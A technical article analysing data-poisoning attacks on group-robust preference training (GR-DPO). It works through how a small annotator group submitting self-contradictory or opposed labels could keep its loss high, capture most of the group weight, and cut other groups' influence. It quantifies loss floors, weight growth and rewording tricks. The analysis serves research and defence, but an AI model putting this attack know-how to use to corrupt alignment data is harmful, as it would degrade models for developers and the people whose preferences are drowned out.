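# Data poisoning attacks that exploit adaptive group reweighting in preference training

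## Preference training with declared groups, and what an attacker could control

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. One possible target is preference training, the stage at which developers adjust a language model using people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Because people disagree, some training methods sort them into declared groups, such as countries, and give extra weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. The general technique is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It keeps a large majority's preferences from overriding those of a small minority. However, an attacker who controls a small group may be able to exploit it by submitting preferences that no model can satisfy, so that the group always appears badly served and its weight keeps rising.

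### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Developers usually learn from these labels using the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, and takes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to be 1 / (1 + exp(-(reward of A - reward of B))). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises to 90% when A's reward is about 2.2 higher.

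In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two steps. The derivation is short, and Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, go through it. The policy that best trades reward against drift has a known formula, and one can solve that formula for the reward. The reward of a response comes out as a constant, beta, times the log of the ratio between its new probability and its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one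 reward is subtracted from the other. The difference that remains is the margin:

margin = beta × [log(new probability of winner / reference probability of winner) - log(new probability of loser / reference probability of loser)]

The DPO loss on the pair is log(1 + exp(-margin)), the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the annotator's label.

Suppose the reference policy gives the winning response a probability of 0.02 and the losing one 0.04, and beta is 0.5. Before training, the margin is zero even though the reference policy favors the losing response, because the margin measures only the change from the reference policy. The loss is then log 2, or 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the margin becomes 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41. Had the annotator chosen the other response, the same trained model would have a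 margin of -0.69 on the pair and a loss of 1.10. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows and rises without limit as the margin becomes more negative, so a group whose labels contradict the model can have a very high loss.

### Why averages favor the majority

Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all pairs, so each group's weight equals its share of the data. For example, one prompt might have two responses, A and B, and 100 labels, with 90 from a group whose members all prefer A and 10 from a group whose members all prefer B. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, the average loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that A is better is 90%. The majority's loss is then 0.11 and the minority's is 2.30.

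A worst-group objective replaces the average loss with the highest group loss, where a group's loss is the average over its own pairs. In the example, the highest loss is lowest when the model is indifferent between A and B, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. This lowers the minority's loss a great deal and raises the majority's by a fair amount. Minimizing a weighted average in which each group has a weight of one half gives the same result. In practice, trainers use group weights and raise those of high-loss groups during training. In this example, a group with a tenth of the data ends up with half of the weight in the training objective.

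Ramesh and colleagues applied this objective to DPO and called the method group robust DPO, or GR-DPO. They rescale for group size so that groups with little data are not at a disadvantage. They also add the group's name or index to the prompt, which lets the model learn different answers for different groups and reduces the direct conflict in the example above. The groups still compete, because they share one set of model parameters and some are harder to fit than others. The main test on real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan and a small open model, Gemma-2B. This test used a variant called GR-IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared loss. Training put more weight on the two countries where the model had performed worst from the start. The worst group's loss and accuracy both improved over the unweighted version, and the gap between the countries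 where the model performed best and worst narrowed.

That experiment is modest, covering five countries and one 2024-era model, and by the paper's own account the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to fit. But the problem it addresses is real. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from the same problem in a different family of methods, where a policy that is provably good for the population as a whole has no such guarantee for any subgroup.

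### Where the group labels come from

The trainer takes the group label as given throughout. How easily an attacker could get a label depends on who assigns it, which varies a lot.

Countries recorded in a survey are probably the hardest declared groups to fake. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built about 500,000 preference pairs for 20 countries from a long-running international values survey, using language models to turn each respondent's answers into prompts and responses. The survey's trained interviewers question nationally representative samples face to face. An outsider has no obvious way to poison the data without tampering with the survey or the conversion software.

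Annotator profiles are easier to falsify. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records demographic details for 1,500 participants, and its researchers sorted some free-text self-descriptions into categories by hand. For *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) hired annotators through a data-labeling platform, trained them, and ran attention tests and human audits. These checks help establish the quality of the work but do less to verify where a worker lives. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes owners of US- and Europe-based annotation accounts who hire people in other countries to do the work and split the wage with them. The owners do this for money rather than sabotage, but such an account would put a false country label on every comparison it produced.

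Survey researchers have had the same problem on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India* cites earlier work in which more than 20% of respondents there misstated their age to fit a survey's criteria, and 6% misstated their gender. These figures don't come from preference data, but they suggest that people will declare a false group when they gain from it.

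Ramesh and colleagues mention groups that are not demographic, such as company teams and topics like mathematics or chemistry. A firm that tunes a shared model for several customers would presumably take the group label from the customer's account, so the customer would control all the data under that label. The trainer normally assigns topic labels, though whoever writes the prompts has some influence over which topic they fall under. Brodkey and colleagues consider groups inferred from the custom instructions, settings and saved memory already in a chatbot account, much of which users can edit. Other methods have no declared groups. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) use a clustering algorithm to form six groups from the content of the prompts and responses, so an attacker would have to shape that content to get it into a chosen group.

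### The threat model

The attacker considered here controls the labels of one small declared group, and perhaps its prompts, but has no access to the training code or any other group's data. The attacker can attempt the attack just by knowing or guessing that the trainer reweights by group, without seeing the losses or the weights as they change.

Control over labels alone is a standard assumption. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an annotator who can set any label but cannot change the prompt or the responses, and they argue that this is the most realistic case. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adopts the same restriction. The attackers in both papers differ from the one considered here in which labels they can reach. Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker read the whole labeled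 dataset and flip labels anywhere in it, whereas an attacker confined to one group can flip far fewer labels and would have to compensate through the group's weight.

Control over prompts is a stronger assumption, but a plausible one. In *Community Alignment*, annotators wrote the prompt at every turn of a conversation after the first, and a model supplied the candidate responses. The threat model excludes more powerful attackers, such as the one in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), who runs the training platform and has it flip labels on chosen topics. An attacker with that much control doesn't need to exploit group weights.

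A few annotators could be enough to fill a small group. In the survey data that Ramesh and colleagues used, the smallest group, China, has a data size of 309, about 12% of the total. The median annotator in *Community Alignment* contributed 67 comparisons, so five such annotators could fill a group of that size. *Community Alignment* itself would be a much harder target, because it drew on 3,603 annotators, and an even split would put about 720 in each country. The attack is therefore mainly a threat to schemes that divide their annotators into many small groups, or that give one customer control of a whole group. Even then, an attacker has to get hostile workers into the pool. This section assumes such access without verifying it, as does *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies poisoned preference data for image generators.

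An attacker in this position could be after different things, and they call for different labels.

One attacker's aim is to steer the model toward a particular behavior, such as favoring a brand or complying with a type of request it would otherwise refuse. This requires payload labels, which consistently reward that behavior. Kusaka and colleagues formalize steering as moving the trained model to a target policy while flipping as few labels as possible.

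An attacker, such as a competitor or a vandal, might also want to degrade the model without caring what it does instead. Success would make answers worse for everyone, so a developer is most likely to notice this kind of attack before release.

Lastly, an attacker could deprive other groups of influence. Group weights sum to 1, so any weight one group gains must come from the others. With five groups at 0.2 each, an attacker who pushes one to 0.8 leaves the others with 0.05 each. This does harm even if the model learns nothing from the attacker's labels, because it learns less from everyone else's. Self-contradictory labels, which rank A above B in one place and B above A in another, seem best suited to this. They are badly suited to steering the model because they cancel out, so an attacker who wants both to gain weight and to steer with it has to mix contradictory labels with consistent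 ones.

All of this is inferred from the objective, not observed in an attack. Jian and Yang come close to testing it. Their method includes group reweighting and they test it on poisoned preferences, but they flipped labels across the whole training set rather than within one group.

### Malice, carelessness and honest disagreement

Careless annotators can also produce contradictory labels within a group, so such labels are not evidence of an attack. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* used invented medical conditions to check responses, and 14.4% of Mechanical Turk respondents claimed to have one, compared with 0.5% in a professionally recruited panel. A further estimate from the same data is that nearly a quarter of the Mechanical Turk sample may have been careless or misrepresenting themselves.

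People in the same group also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, which chatbot responses they preferred. In every country, a substantial share of respondents fell into each of the four quadrants formed by two value scales, one running from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. If a country splits evenly on a pair of responses, a model that gives the whole country one answer can't satisfy both halves, so the country's loss on that pair stays high even if everyone answers sincerely.

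Developers sometimes try to remove carelessness while keeping disagreement. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected written criteria on how a chatbot should respond from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They deleted items that contradicted themselves, such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side", but in the full version of the dataset they kept items from different people that conflicted with each other. They could tell the two apart because participants had explained in words what they wanted. A preference label is one bit, with no explanation unless the developer pays for one.

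If a declared group gives ten labels to the same pair, five for each response, the labels might come from ten sincere people who disagree, ten bored people clicking at random, or one person with ten accounts. The group loss is the same in all three cases, so a rule that sets weights from group loss alone will treat them identically.

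## How the training rule turns a group's loss into weight

GR-DPO is a convenient rule of this kind to take apart, because Ramesh and colleagues published the whole algorithm and it is short.

The objective has two layers:

minimize over policies: the maximum, over all possible group weights, of (weight 1 × loss 1 + weight 2 × loss 2 + ...)

For any fixed policy, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so this objective is equivalent to the worst-group objective. Ramesh and colleagues treat it as a zero-sum game in which training updates the policy to lower the weighted loss and the weights to raise it.

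In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use an update that moves a little weight toward high-loss groups at each step. It replaced an earlier version of group DRO that gave all the weight to the worst group at each step, which they found unstable in some settings. GR-DPO adapts the gradual update to preference pairs. In TPO, Jian and Yang use the same kind of update but restrict the weights to a limited set, whereas a weight in GR-DPO can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

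### One training step

Each step of GR-DPO has four parts.

1. The trainer draws one preference pair at random from the whole dataset. If a group has N_g of the N pairs, the pair comes from that group with probability N_g / N.
2. The trainer computes the DPO loss on the pair and multiplies the group's weight by exp(step size × N × loss / N_g).
3. The trainer divides every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
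4. The trainer adjusts the model to lower the loss on this pair, and scales the adjustment by the group's new weight and by N / N_g.

The DPO loss is always positive, so the second part always raises the weight of the sampled group. A group loses weight only through the third part, when other groups' weights have grown faster.

The adjustment in the fourth part raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one. Ordinary DPO already scales this adjustment by the probability the model implies for the opposite label. A pair with a margin of 2.2 gets a tenth of the full adjustment, a pair with a margin of zero gets half, and a pair with a margin of -2.2 gets nine tenths. GR-DPO also multiplies the adjustment by the group weight, which depends on the group's whole history. Two pairs that the model fits equally badly can therefore change it by very different amounts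 if one comes from a group with a history of high losses.

### The factor N / N_g

Suppose a group has 50 pairs in a dataset of 10,000. Training draws from it once in 200 steps on average, and each time the rule multiplies the loss by N / N_g, the dataset size divided by the group size, which here is 200. The two effects cancel, and Ramesh and colleagues prove that the scaled loss on a random draw equals the group's true loss on average. A group of 50 pairs and a group of 5,000 with the same loss therefore gain weight at the same average rate.

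The method is meant to give each pair in a small group more weight, but this also makes small groups easy to attack. With five groups at a weight of 0.2 each, every pair in the 50-pair group carries 0.4% of the training objective, compared with 0.01% in ordinary DPO. The attacker therefore has a 40-fold advantage per pair before any weight has moved, because the groups start with equal weights. Adaptive reweighting can multiply that advantage by at most five, since a group's weight can't go above 1, while the other groups' weights can shrink by any factor.

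The factor N / N_g also makes training noisier. Ramesh and colleagues prove an error bound for GR-DPO that grows with the square root of the ratio of N to the size of the smallest group. That ratio is 5 for five equal groups and 200 for a dataset whose smallest group has 50 of 10,000 pairs, so the second dataset needs 40 times as many steps to reach the same bound. They also analyze a variant without the factor, which picks a group uniformly at random and then a pair within it. Its error bound depends on the number of groups, not the size of the smallest one. They chose the first version because they found it the most numerically stable. An attacker would have little reason to prefer either version, because both move weight toward high-loss groups at a rate that doesn't depend on group size.

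### How a lasting gap compounds

Repeatedly multiplying a group's weight by exp(step size × loss) is the same as multiplying it once by exp(step size × total loss so far). The weights therefore depend on the differences between groups' cumulative losses, so adding the same amount to every group's loss would not change them.

In a small example, five groups each start at a weight of 0.2. Four have a loss of 0.40, and the fifth is stuck at 0.69. The step size is 0.01. A full update multiplies each group's weight by exp(0.01 × its loss), then rescales all five. (One random draw has the same average effect on a log scale.) Each full update multiplies the stuck group's weight relative to each other group's by exp(0.01 × 0.29), an increase of only 0.3%. After 1,000 updates, that relative weight has grown by a factor of exp(2.9), or about 18, and the stuck group holds 18 / (18 + 4) = 0.82 of the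 total.

| Full updates | Weight of the stuck group | Weight of each other group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

The stuck group needs about 480 updates to get half of the weight. If its loss gap were a tenth as large, it would still get half, but after about 4,800 updates. A small gap that persists eventually gives a group more weight than a large gap that training soon removes.

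The stuck group's loss of 0.69 is the loss that every group has before training, so on average the weights don't move at first. They begin to move once some groups' losses fall faster than others', and a group that can't improve gains weight because the rest are improving. If the other four groups' losses fell to zero, the stuck group would reach half of the weight in about 200 updates.

Because training draws one pair at a time, the weight changes much less smoothly than the table suggests. Suppose the stuck group has 50 of the 10,000 pairs, and the other four groups are equal in size. The first time training draws one of the stuck group's pairs, the second part of the step multiplies the group's weight by exp(0.01 × 200 × 0.69), or about 4, which takes it from 0.2 to 0.5. The fourth part uses the new weight, so this one pair moves the model about 100 times as far as it would in ordinary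 DPO. Over the next 200 steps or so, draws from the other groups bring the weight down to about 0.31, and the next jump starts from there. A trainer who watched the weights would probably notice jumps this large and choose a smaller step size.

The effect of a step size also depends on the scale of the loss. Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 in their synthetic tests of GR-DPO. With two groups at equal weights and a steady loss gap of 0.29, that would give the worse group 91% of the weight after 16 full updates. In their tests on survey answers, where the loss was in the thousands, they used a step size of 0.0000005, a million times smaller.

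### Where the weights settle

The example assumes that losses stay the same while weights change, but in real training the losses change too. As a group gains weight, the model fits it better and its loss tends to fall. The other groups count for less, so their losses tend to rise. If the losses become equal, the weights stop changing. In the earlier example of a majority that preferred response A and a minority that preferred B, this happens when each group has a weight of one half.

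But the groups' losses might never become equal, because each group has a loss floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on its data. A group with a high enough floor can still have the highest loss even when all the training weight is on it.

One group can take all the weight when a policy that is best for that group still leaves it with the highest loss, ties included. Call the group K, and let F be the lowest loss any policy can achieve on it. The worst-group loss can never go below F, because K's own loss can't. If some policy brings K down to F and leaves every other group at F or lower, that policy minimizes the worst-group loss. A weight of 1 on K is consistent with this solution because no other group has a higher loss. If no such policy exists, every policy that is best for K leaves some other group with a higher loss than K. That group then gains weight, so K can't hold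 all of it.

Linear regression gives a version with exact numbers. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, write a group's squared-error loss as the sum of two terms. One is the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the group's own best coefficients, and the other is noise that no coefficients can remove. Take two groups and a single coefficient measured on the same scale in both. Let D be the squared distance between the groups' best coefficients, and let E be the first group's noise minus the second's. For any weights, the best coefficient is the weighted average of the two groups' best ones. Setting the two losses equal then gives

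final weight of the first group = 1/2 + E / (2D)

If the two groups are equally noisy, each ends up with half of the weight, however many data points it has. Extra noise in one group (E) raises that group's final weight. Disagreement between the groups (D) pulls the weight back toward one half, because a model that fits one group well then fits the other badly. If E is 0.7 and D is 0.9, the noisier group ends up with 0.89 of the weight. Once E is as large as D, the noisier group gets all of it.

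Mo and colleagues describe the same outcome, noting that group DRO can degenerate into optimizing for one dominating group, however the others fare. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), Konti, Tschand and colleagues encounter the problem in medicine, where they group patients by the combination of tests they have had. Some combinations are poor predictors of a patient's outcome, so worst-group training may put weight on patients who are simply hard to predict. They also point out that subtracting a constant from each group's loss doesn't affect ordinary training, since it only shifts the average loss by a constant. It does matter with adaptive weights, because the irreducible part of a group's loss counts toward the group's weight even though the model can't learn anything from it.

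The derivation also gives an upper limit on the damage an attack on GR-DPO can do. The reference policy gives every group a loss of 0.69, so no group's floor can be above 0.69, and neither can the worst-group loss at the exact solution. A group that took all the weight could undo everything the other groups gained from preference training, but it could not push their average losses above where they started. This limit applies only to average loss on the training pairs, so a model within it could still behave harmfully on particular prompts.

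Real training may not reach the exact solution either. Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when the loss is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley), but the proof is about the average of all the models produced during training. Ramesh and colleagues prove the same kind of result for GR-DPO when only the last layer of a language model is trained, though their algorithm outputs the final model rather than the average. There is no such guarantee when the whole network is trained. Sagawa and colleagues give a small non-convex example with two data points, in which the best possible worst-case loss is 0.6 but every fixed choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. In a case like that, adaptive weights cannot settle on values that yield the best model, and they might swing back and forth.

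Such swings are slow because the weights depend on past losses. After 2,000 updates in the fixed-gap example, the stuck group has about 330 times the weight of any other. If the other groups' losses then rose to 0.29 above the stuck group's, the weights would take another 2,000 updates to become equal again. Until then, the model would be training mostly on a group that no longer had the highest loss.

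### What the experiments measured

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on survey answers. None of these tests included an attacker, but they are still the best evidence of how the method behaves in preference training.

The synthetic tests used two groups, 300 labeled comparisons and a simple model in which the true rewards were known. In some tests, one group had four times as much data as the other. In others, the groups differed in difficulty. One group compared options that were far apart and therefore easy to distinguish, while the other compared options that were close together. Over 20 runs, GR-DPO had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and a version with fixed weights that correct only for group size. Its lead over the fixed weights was small when the groups differed only in size, and larger when they also differed in difficulty. This pattern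 would be expected if the adaptive weights respond to difficulty, which an attacker would have to fake.

Ramesh and colleagues mixed the average loss and the worst-group loss in different proportions, using GR-IPO, the squared-loss variant. As they put more emphasis on the worst group, its loss fell and the average loss rose. A lower worst-group loss also doesn't always mean better choices, even with honest data. In one set-up, GR-IPO reached a lower worst-group loss than its unweighted counterpart but chose options with lower true reward.

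The test on survey answers used the same variant, which is based on the IPO loss. IPO is the squared difference between a pair's unscaled margin (the margin before multiplying by beta) and a target of 1 / (2 × beta). The test used a beta of 0.01, which makes the target 50, so every pair starts with a loss of 2,500 and the five countries began with equal losses. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two that gained weight were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so weight went to the countries that were hard to fit rather than to those with little data.

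The weights stayed roughly between 0.1 and 0.4 over about 30,000 iterations. A constant gap of 500 between one country and the other four would have raised that country's weight from 0.2 to about 0.75 in 10,000 full updates. Either the actual gaps were smaller or didn't last as long, or the training schedule limited how much the weights changed.

The way the researchers built the preference pairs probably helped. For each question and country, they took the most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. If Nigerians split 55 to 45 on a question, the training data recorded only that Nigeria preferred the first answer. As a result, no country's labels contradicted each other, and because the prompts named the country, a model with enough capacity could in principle have fitted all five. The experiment shows weight flowing to groups that are hard to fit, but it doesn't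 test a group that is impossible to fit, which is the case the attack relies on.

The training schedule divided the model's learning rate by ten and halved the step size for the group weights whenever the worst group's loss on held-out data failed to improve for 4,000 iterations. A group that can never improve would keep triggering these cuts. The smaller step size would slow the shift of weight toward that group, but the lower learning rate would slow learning for every group. After two cuts, the learning rate would be a hundredth of its original value. An attacker could then do damage without gaining much weight, provided that the attacker's pairs were also in the held-out data.

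A researcher could test this by adding a sixth country with contradictory labels and watching how the group weights change, since each of these training runs took only three to five hours on a single machine.

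## How contradictory preferences keep a group's loss high

How long a group's loss stays high depends on what its labels contradict. No model can perfectly fit labels that contradict each other, so the loss on them never falls to zero. Labels that agree with each other but reverse the preferences of other groups or the current model can produce a much higher loss, but a model can often learn them, and then the loss falls.

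### Self-contradictory labels and the loss floor

Take one prompt with responses A and B. Suppose a share q of the group's labels prefer A and the rest prefer B. The model gives each response a single probability, so it has a single margin for the pair. Let m be that margin in A's favor. A label for A then has a loss of log(1 + exp(-m)), and a label for B has a loss of log(1 + exp(m)), because reversing the label changes the sign of the margin. The group's average loss on the pair is

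q × log(1 + exp(-m)) + (1 - q) × log(1 + exp(m))

The slope of this curve is p - q, where p is the model's implied probability that A is better. The loss is therefore lowest when p equals q, which means that the model can do no better than match the split in the labels. Substituting that back in gives

loss floor = -q × log(q) - (1 - q) × log(1 - q)

This minimum loss is the entropy of the split, a standard measure of how unpredictable a yes-or-no outcome is. It is zero when all the labels agree and highest when they split evenly, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693. At an even split the best margin is zero, which the reference policy already has, so training can't lower the group's loss.

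IPO (identity preference optimization) has a similar floor. Let h be the unscaled margin in A's favor and T the target, 1 / (2 × beta). The average loss is q × (h - T)² + (1 - q) × (h + T)². It is lowest at h = (2q - 1) × T, which gives

loss floor = 4q(1 - q) × T² = 4q(1 - q) / (4 × beta²)

At an even split, this floor is again the loss of the reference policy. With the survey test's beta of 0.01, the floor is 2,500 for an even split and 1,875 for a 75–25 split. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write the IPO loss using the scaled margin, which multiplies every loss by beta squared, so the highest floor is 0.25. Both versions have the same best policy, but at this beta their losses differ by a factor of 10,000, so they need very different step sizes for the group weights.

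Im and Li also cover SLiC, whose loss falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. All three losses are convex, meaning their curves never bend downward. For any convex loss, the average of the losses at m and -m is at least the loss at zero, so the average loss on evenly split labels can't fall below the reference policy's loss. Switching to another convex loss doesn't remove this floor, but it does affect how quickly the floor drops as the labels become less evenly split.

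| Split of the labels | DPO floor | DPO floor as a share of the reference policy's loss | Same for IPO | Same for SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.693 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.673 | 97% | 96% | 80% |
| 75 to 25 | 0.562 | 81% | 75% | 50% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.325 | 47% | 36% | 20% |
| 100 to 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The minimum DPO loss barely changes when the labels are split almost evenly between two responses. A 60–40 split lowers it by only 0.02 compared with an even split, so an attacker doesn't have to balance the labels exactly.

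A self-contradictory group can also have a loss well above its floor. If training on other groups has given the model a margin of m on the same pair, the average loss on evenly split labels is exactly m/2 higher than the loss on the label those groups prefer. At a margin of 4, the two losses are 2.02 and 0.02.

Typical margins are much smaller. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained three models of about 3 billion parameters for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human judgments about chatbot replies. On test pairs excluded from training, the average DPO loss fell from 0.693 to between 0.60 and 0.63, and the average margin rose to between 0.31 and 0.49. A group that submitted both possible labels for every test pair would therefore have a loss of 0.78 to 0.84 on these models. Training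 on the group's own pairs would lower that to 0.69 but no further.

### Opposed labels and group names

If the model favors one response by a margin of 4, a label for the other response has a loss of log(1 + exp(4)), or 4.02, almost six times the highest minimum loss that self-contradictory labels can cause. With IPO, if the model has exactly reached its target for the other groups, an opposed group's loss is four times its loss under the reference policy. The effect would be milder at the margins that Jiang and colleagues measured, where reversing every label in their test set would give a DPO loss of 0.94 to 1.09.

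However, a model can learn opposed labels if the prompt shows which set applies, because each set is consistent. GR-DPO's prompts do this by including the group's name. In the survey test by Ramesh and colleagues, each prompt began with "Opinion of people in", followed by the country and the question. If one country's labels reversed another's, the two countries' prompts would still differ, so the model could have a margin of 4 on the first and -4 on the second. Both countries would then have a loss of 0.02. The name doesn't help the model learn self-contradictory labels, because it is the same for both copies of the pair.

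If the prompts include group names, an opposed group's loss would probably rise from 0.69 as the model learns preferences from the other groups and applies them to the attacker's prompts, then fall once the model learns to associate this group's name with the opposite preference. The group would gain weight before its loss falls and keep some of that advantage for a while afterward. How long this phase would last in a real language model is unknown, but it could be short because "this group prefers the reverse" is a simple rule.

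Without group names, the model has to use the same margin for every group on a shared prompt, as in the earlier example of a majority that prefers A and a minority that prefers B. If the attacker's group always prefers B and has a weight of 0.2, the best policy for those weights gives the attacker's group a loss of 1.61 and the honest groups a loss of 0.22. The attacker's group therefore gains weight quickly at first, but its weight stops rising at one half.

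If the attacker's group instead splits its labels evenly, its loss is higher than the honest groups' loss by half the margin, as long as the honest groups have any margin. The attacker's group gains weight more slowly, but it keeps gaining until it has nearly all the weight. The result on the shared prompts is the same because the margin ends at zero in both cases.

Ramesh and colleagues ran a synthetic test that resembles the unnamed case. Two groups had different true rewards, but the model received identical features for both, so it couldn't distinguish them. When the groups also differed in difficulty, GR-DPO chose better options for the worse-off group than the other methods did. The conflict was fairly mild, though, because groups with reward coefficients of (1, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 3, 1) would agree on many comparisons, whereas an attacker could reverse every label.

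### Disagreement within honest groups

The attack depends on how far the loss of the attacker's group exceeds the losses of the honest groups, which have floors of their own. If one label in four goes against an honest group's prevailing view, that group's floor is 0.56. An attacker's group with a loss of 0.69 is then only 0.13 higher, even if the honest groups reach their floors.

A noise rate of one label in four is realistic. Im and Li cite earlier estimates that about 25% to 30% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are noisy, which corresponds to a minimum loss of 0.56 to 0.61. Jiang and colleagues measured a only slightly higher loss of 0.60 to 0.63 on the same dataset after training, so noisy labels might account for most of the remaining loss. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that the labels in UltraFeedback, another common dataset, disagree with an independent reward model's judgments on 22.9% of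 pairs, though some of those disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes.

Other studies measure how often two people agree. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 randomly chosen samples, compared with 60% to 75% in the paper's reference range. If each annotator picks the prevailing answer with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 - q)². At 80% agreement, about 89% of labels follow the prevailing view and the loss floor is 0.35. At 60% agreement, about 72% do and the floor is 0.59. These estimates assume that every response pair is equally contentious. If some pairs are easy and others split people evenly, the same level of agreement gives a somewhat lower floor.

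People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one annotator had scored two or more very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

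These are scores, not preference labels, and a 15-point change won't always reverse a comparison, so the rate of reversed labels is probably lower. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. Large groups defined by such traits would therefore probably have similar amounts of this noise, and an honest group would seldom stand out because of it.

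Some disagreement has causes other than error. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, argue that annotators disagree for systematic reasons, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to ambiguous wording and differences in values. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to rank responses by personal opinion rather than a shared rubric, so some disagreement within each country was intended. The reason for a disagreement affects the loss floor only if the model's input includes it. For example, if older and younger people in a country want different answers, adding age to the prompt would lower the country's floor.

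The attacker benefits when honest labels are consistent. In the survey test, no country's labels contradicted each other, so the floor on honest groups' loss was zero. A contradictory group added to that data could eventually have a lead as large as the reference policy's entire loss. Labels from language models would also help the attacker. In *TaP*, different models agreed on more than 90% of pairs. By the same conversion, 90% agreement gives a floor of 0.21 and a possible lead of 0.49.

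With human labels, the lead is likely to be much smaller. In the runs by Jiang and colleagues, a self-contradictory group would have a lead of 0.15 to 0.24 if the model applied everyone else's preferences to its pairs. If the model learned to stay neutral on those pairs, the lead would shrink to between 0.06 and 0.09. With a lead of 0.08, the stuck group in the earlier five-group example would need about 1,700 full updates to get half the weight, up from about 480.

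An honest group with very noisy labels could be hard to tell apart from a contradictory one. To protect annotators' privacy, Jiang and colleagues also trained models on randomly flipped labels. By the usual formula for this technique, their two settings flip about 27% and 38% of labels. The average loss on test pairs, whose labels were not flipped, ended at 0.64 to 0.67 with the lower flip rate and 0.68 to 0.69 with the higher one. The second range nearly matches the loss of a group whose labels cancel out completely.

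### Memorized contradictions

The floor of 0.693 is guaranteed only when exactly the same text appears with both labels. If the attacker rewords each copy, or assigns random labels to unrelated pairs, every text has just one label, and a large model could reach zero training loss by memorizing each label.

Memorization wouldn't help the model with new pairs from the same group. Im and Li prove that, in their setting, a model trained on data with half of its labels flipped has an expected error rate of one half on new pairs. New labels from such a group would be as likely to contradict the model's predictions as to match them, so any confident margin would raise the average loss. The loss on pairs held out of training would therefore stay at 0.69 or higher while the training loss fell toward zero.

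GR-DPO sets its weights from the loss on training pairs, measured before the model is updated on each pair. On the first pass through the data, this loss is therefore much like a held-out loss, and memorization can lower it only on later passes. If training lasted a single epoch, the attacker would get most of the benefit of exact duplicates without the risk of submitting any. Over many epochs, the group's training loss would fall and could stop being higher than that of other groups.

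The number of epochs that would take is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues tried to guess labels from a trained model's scores and compared their success on training pairs and test pairs, after subtracting what the base model already revealed. After one epoch of ordinary DPO, they had an extra advantage of 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points on training pairs across three datasets. Models evidently start to memorize labels in the first epoch but are far from memorizing all of them.

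Experiments with deliberately flipped labels also suggest that memorization is slow in preference training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips 20% of labels at random to test a method that gives less weight to pairs on which the model's preference is fragile. At the final checkpoint, flipped labels made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth. The model treated flipped labels differently from clean ones, but the difference was small.

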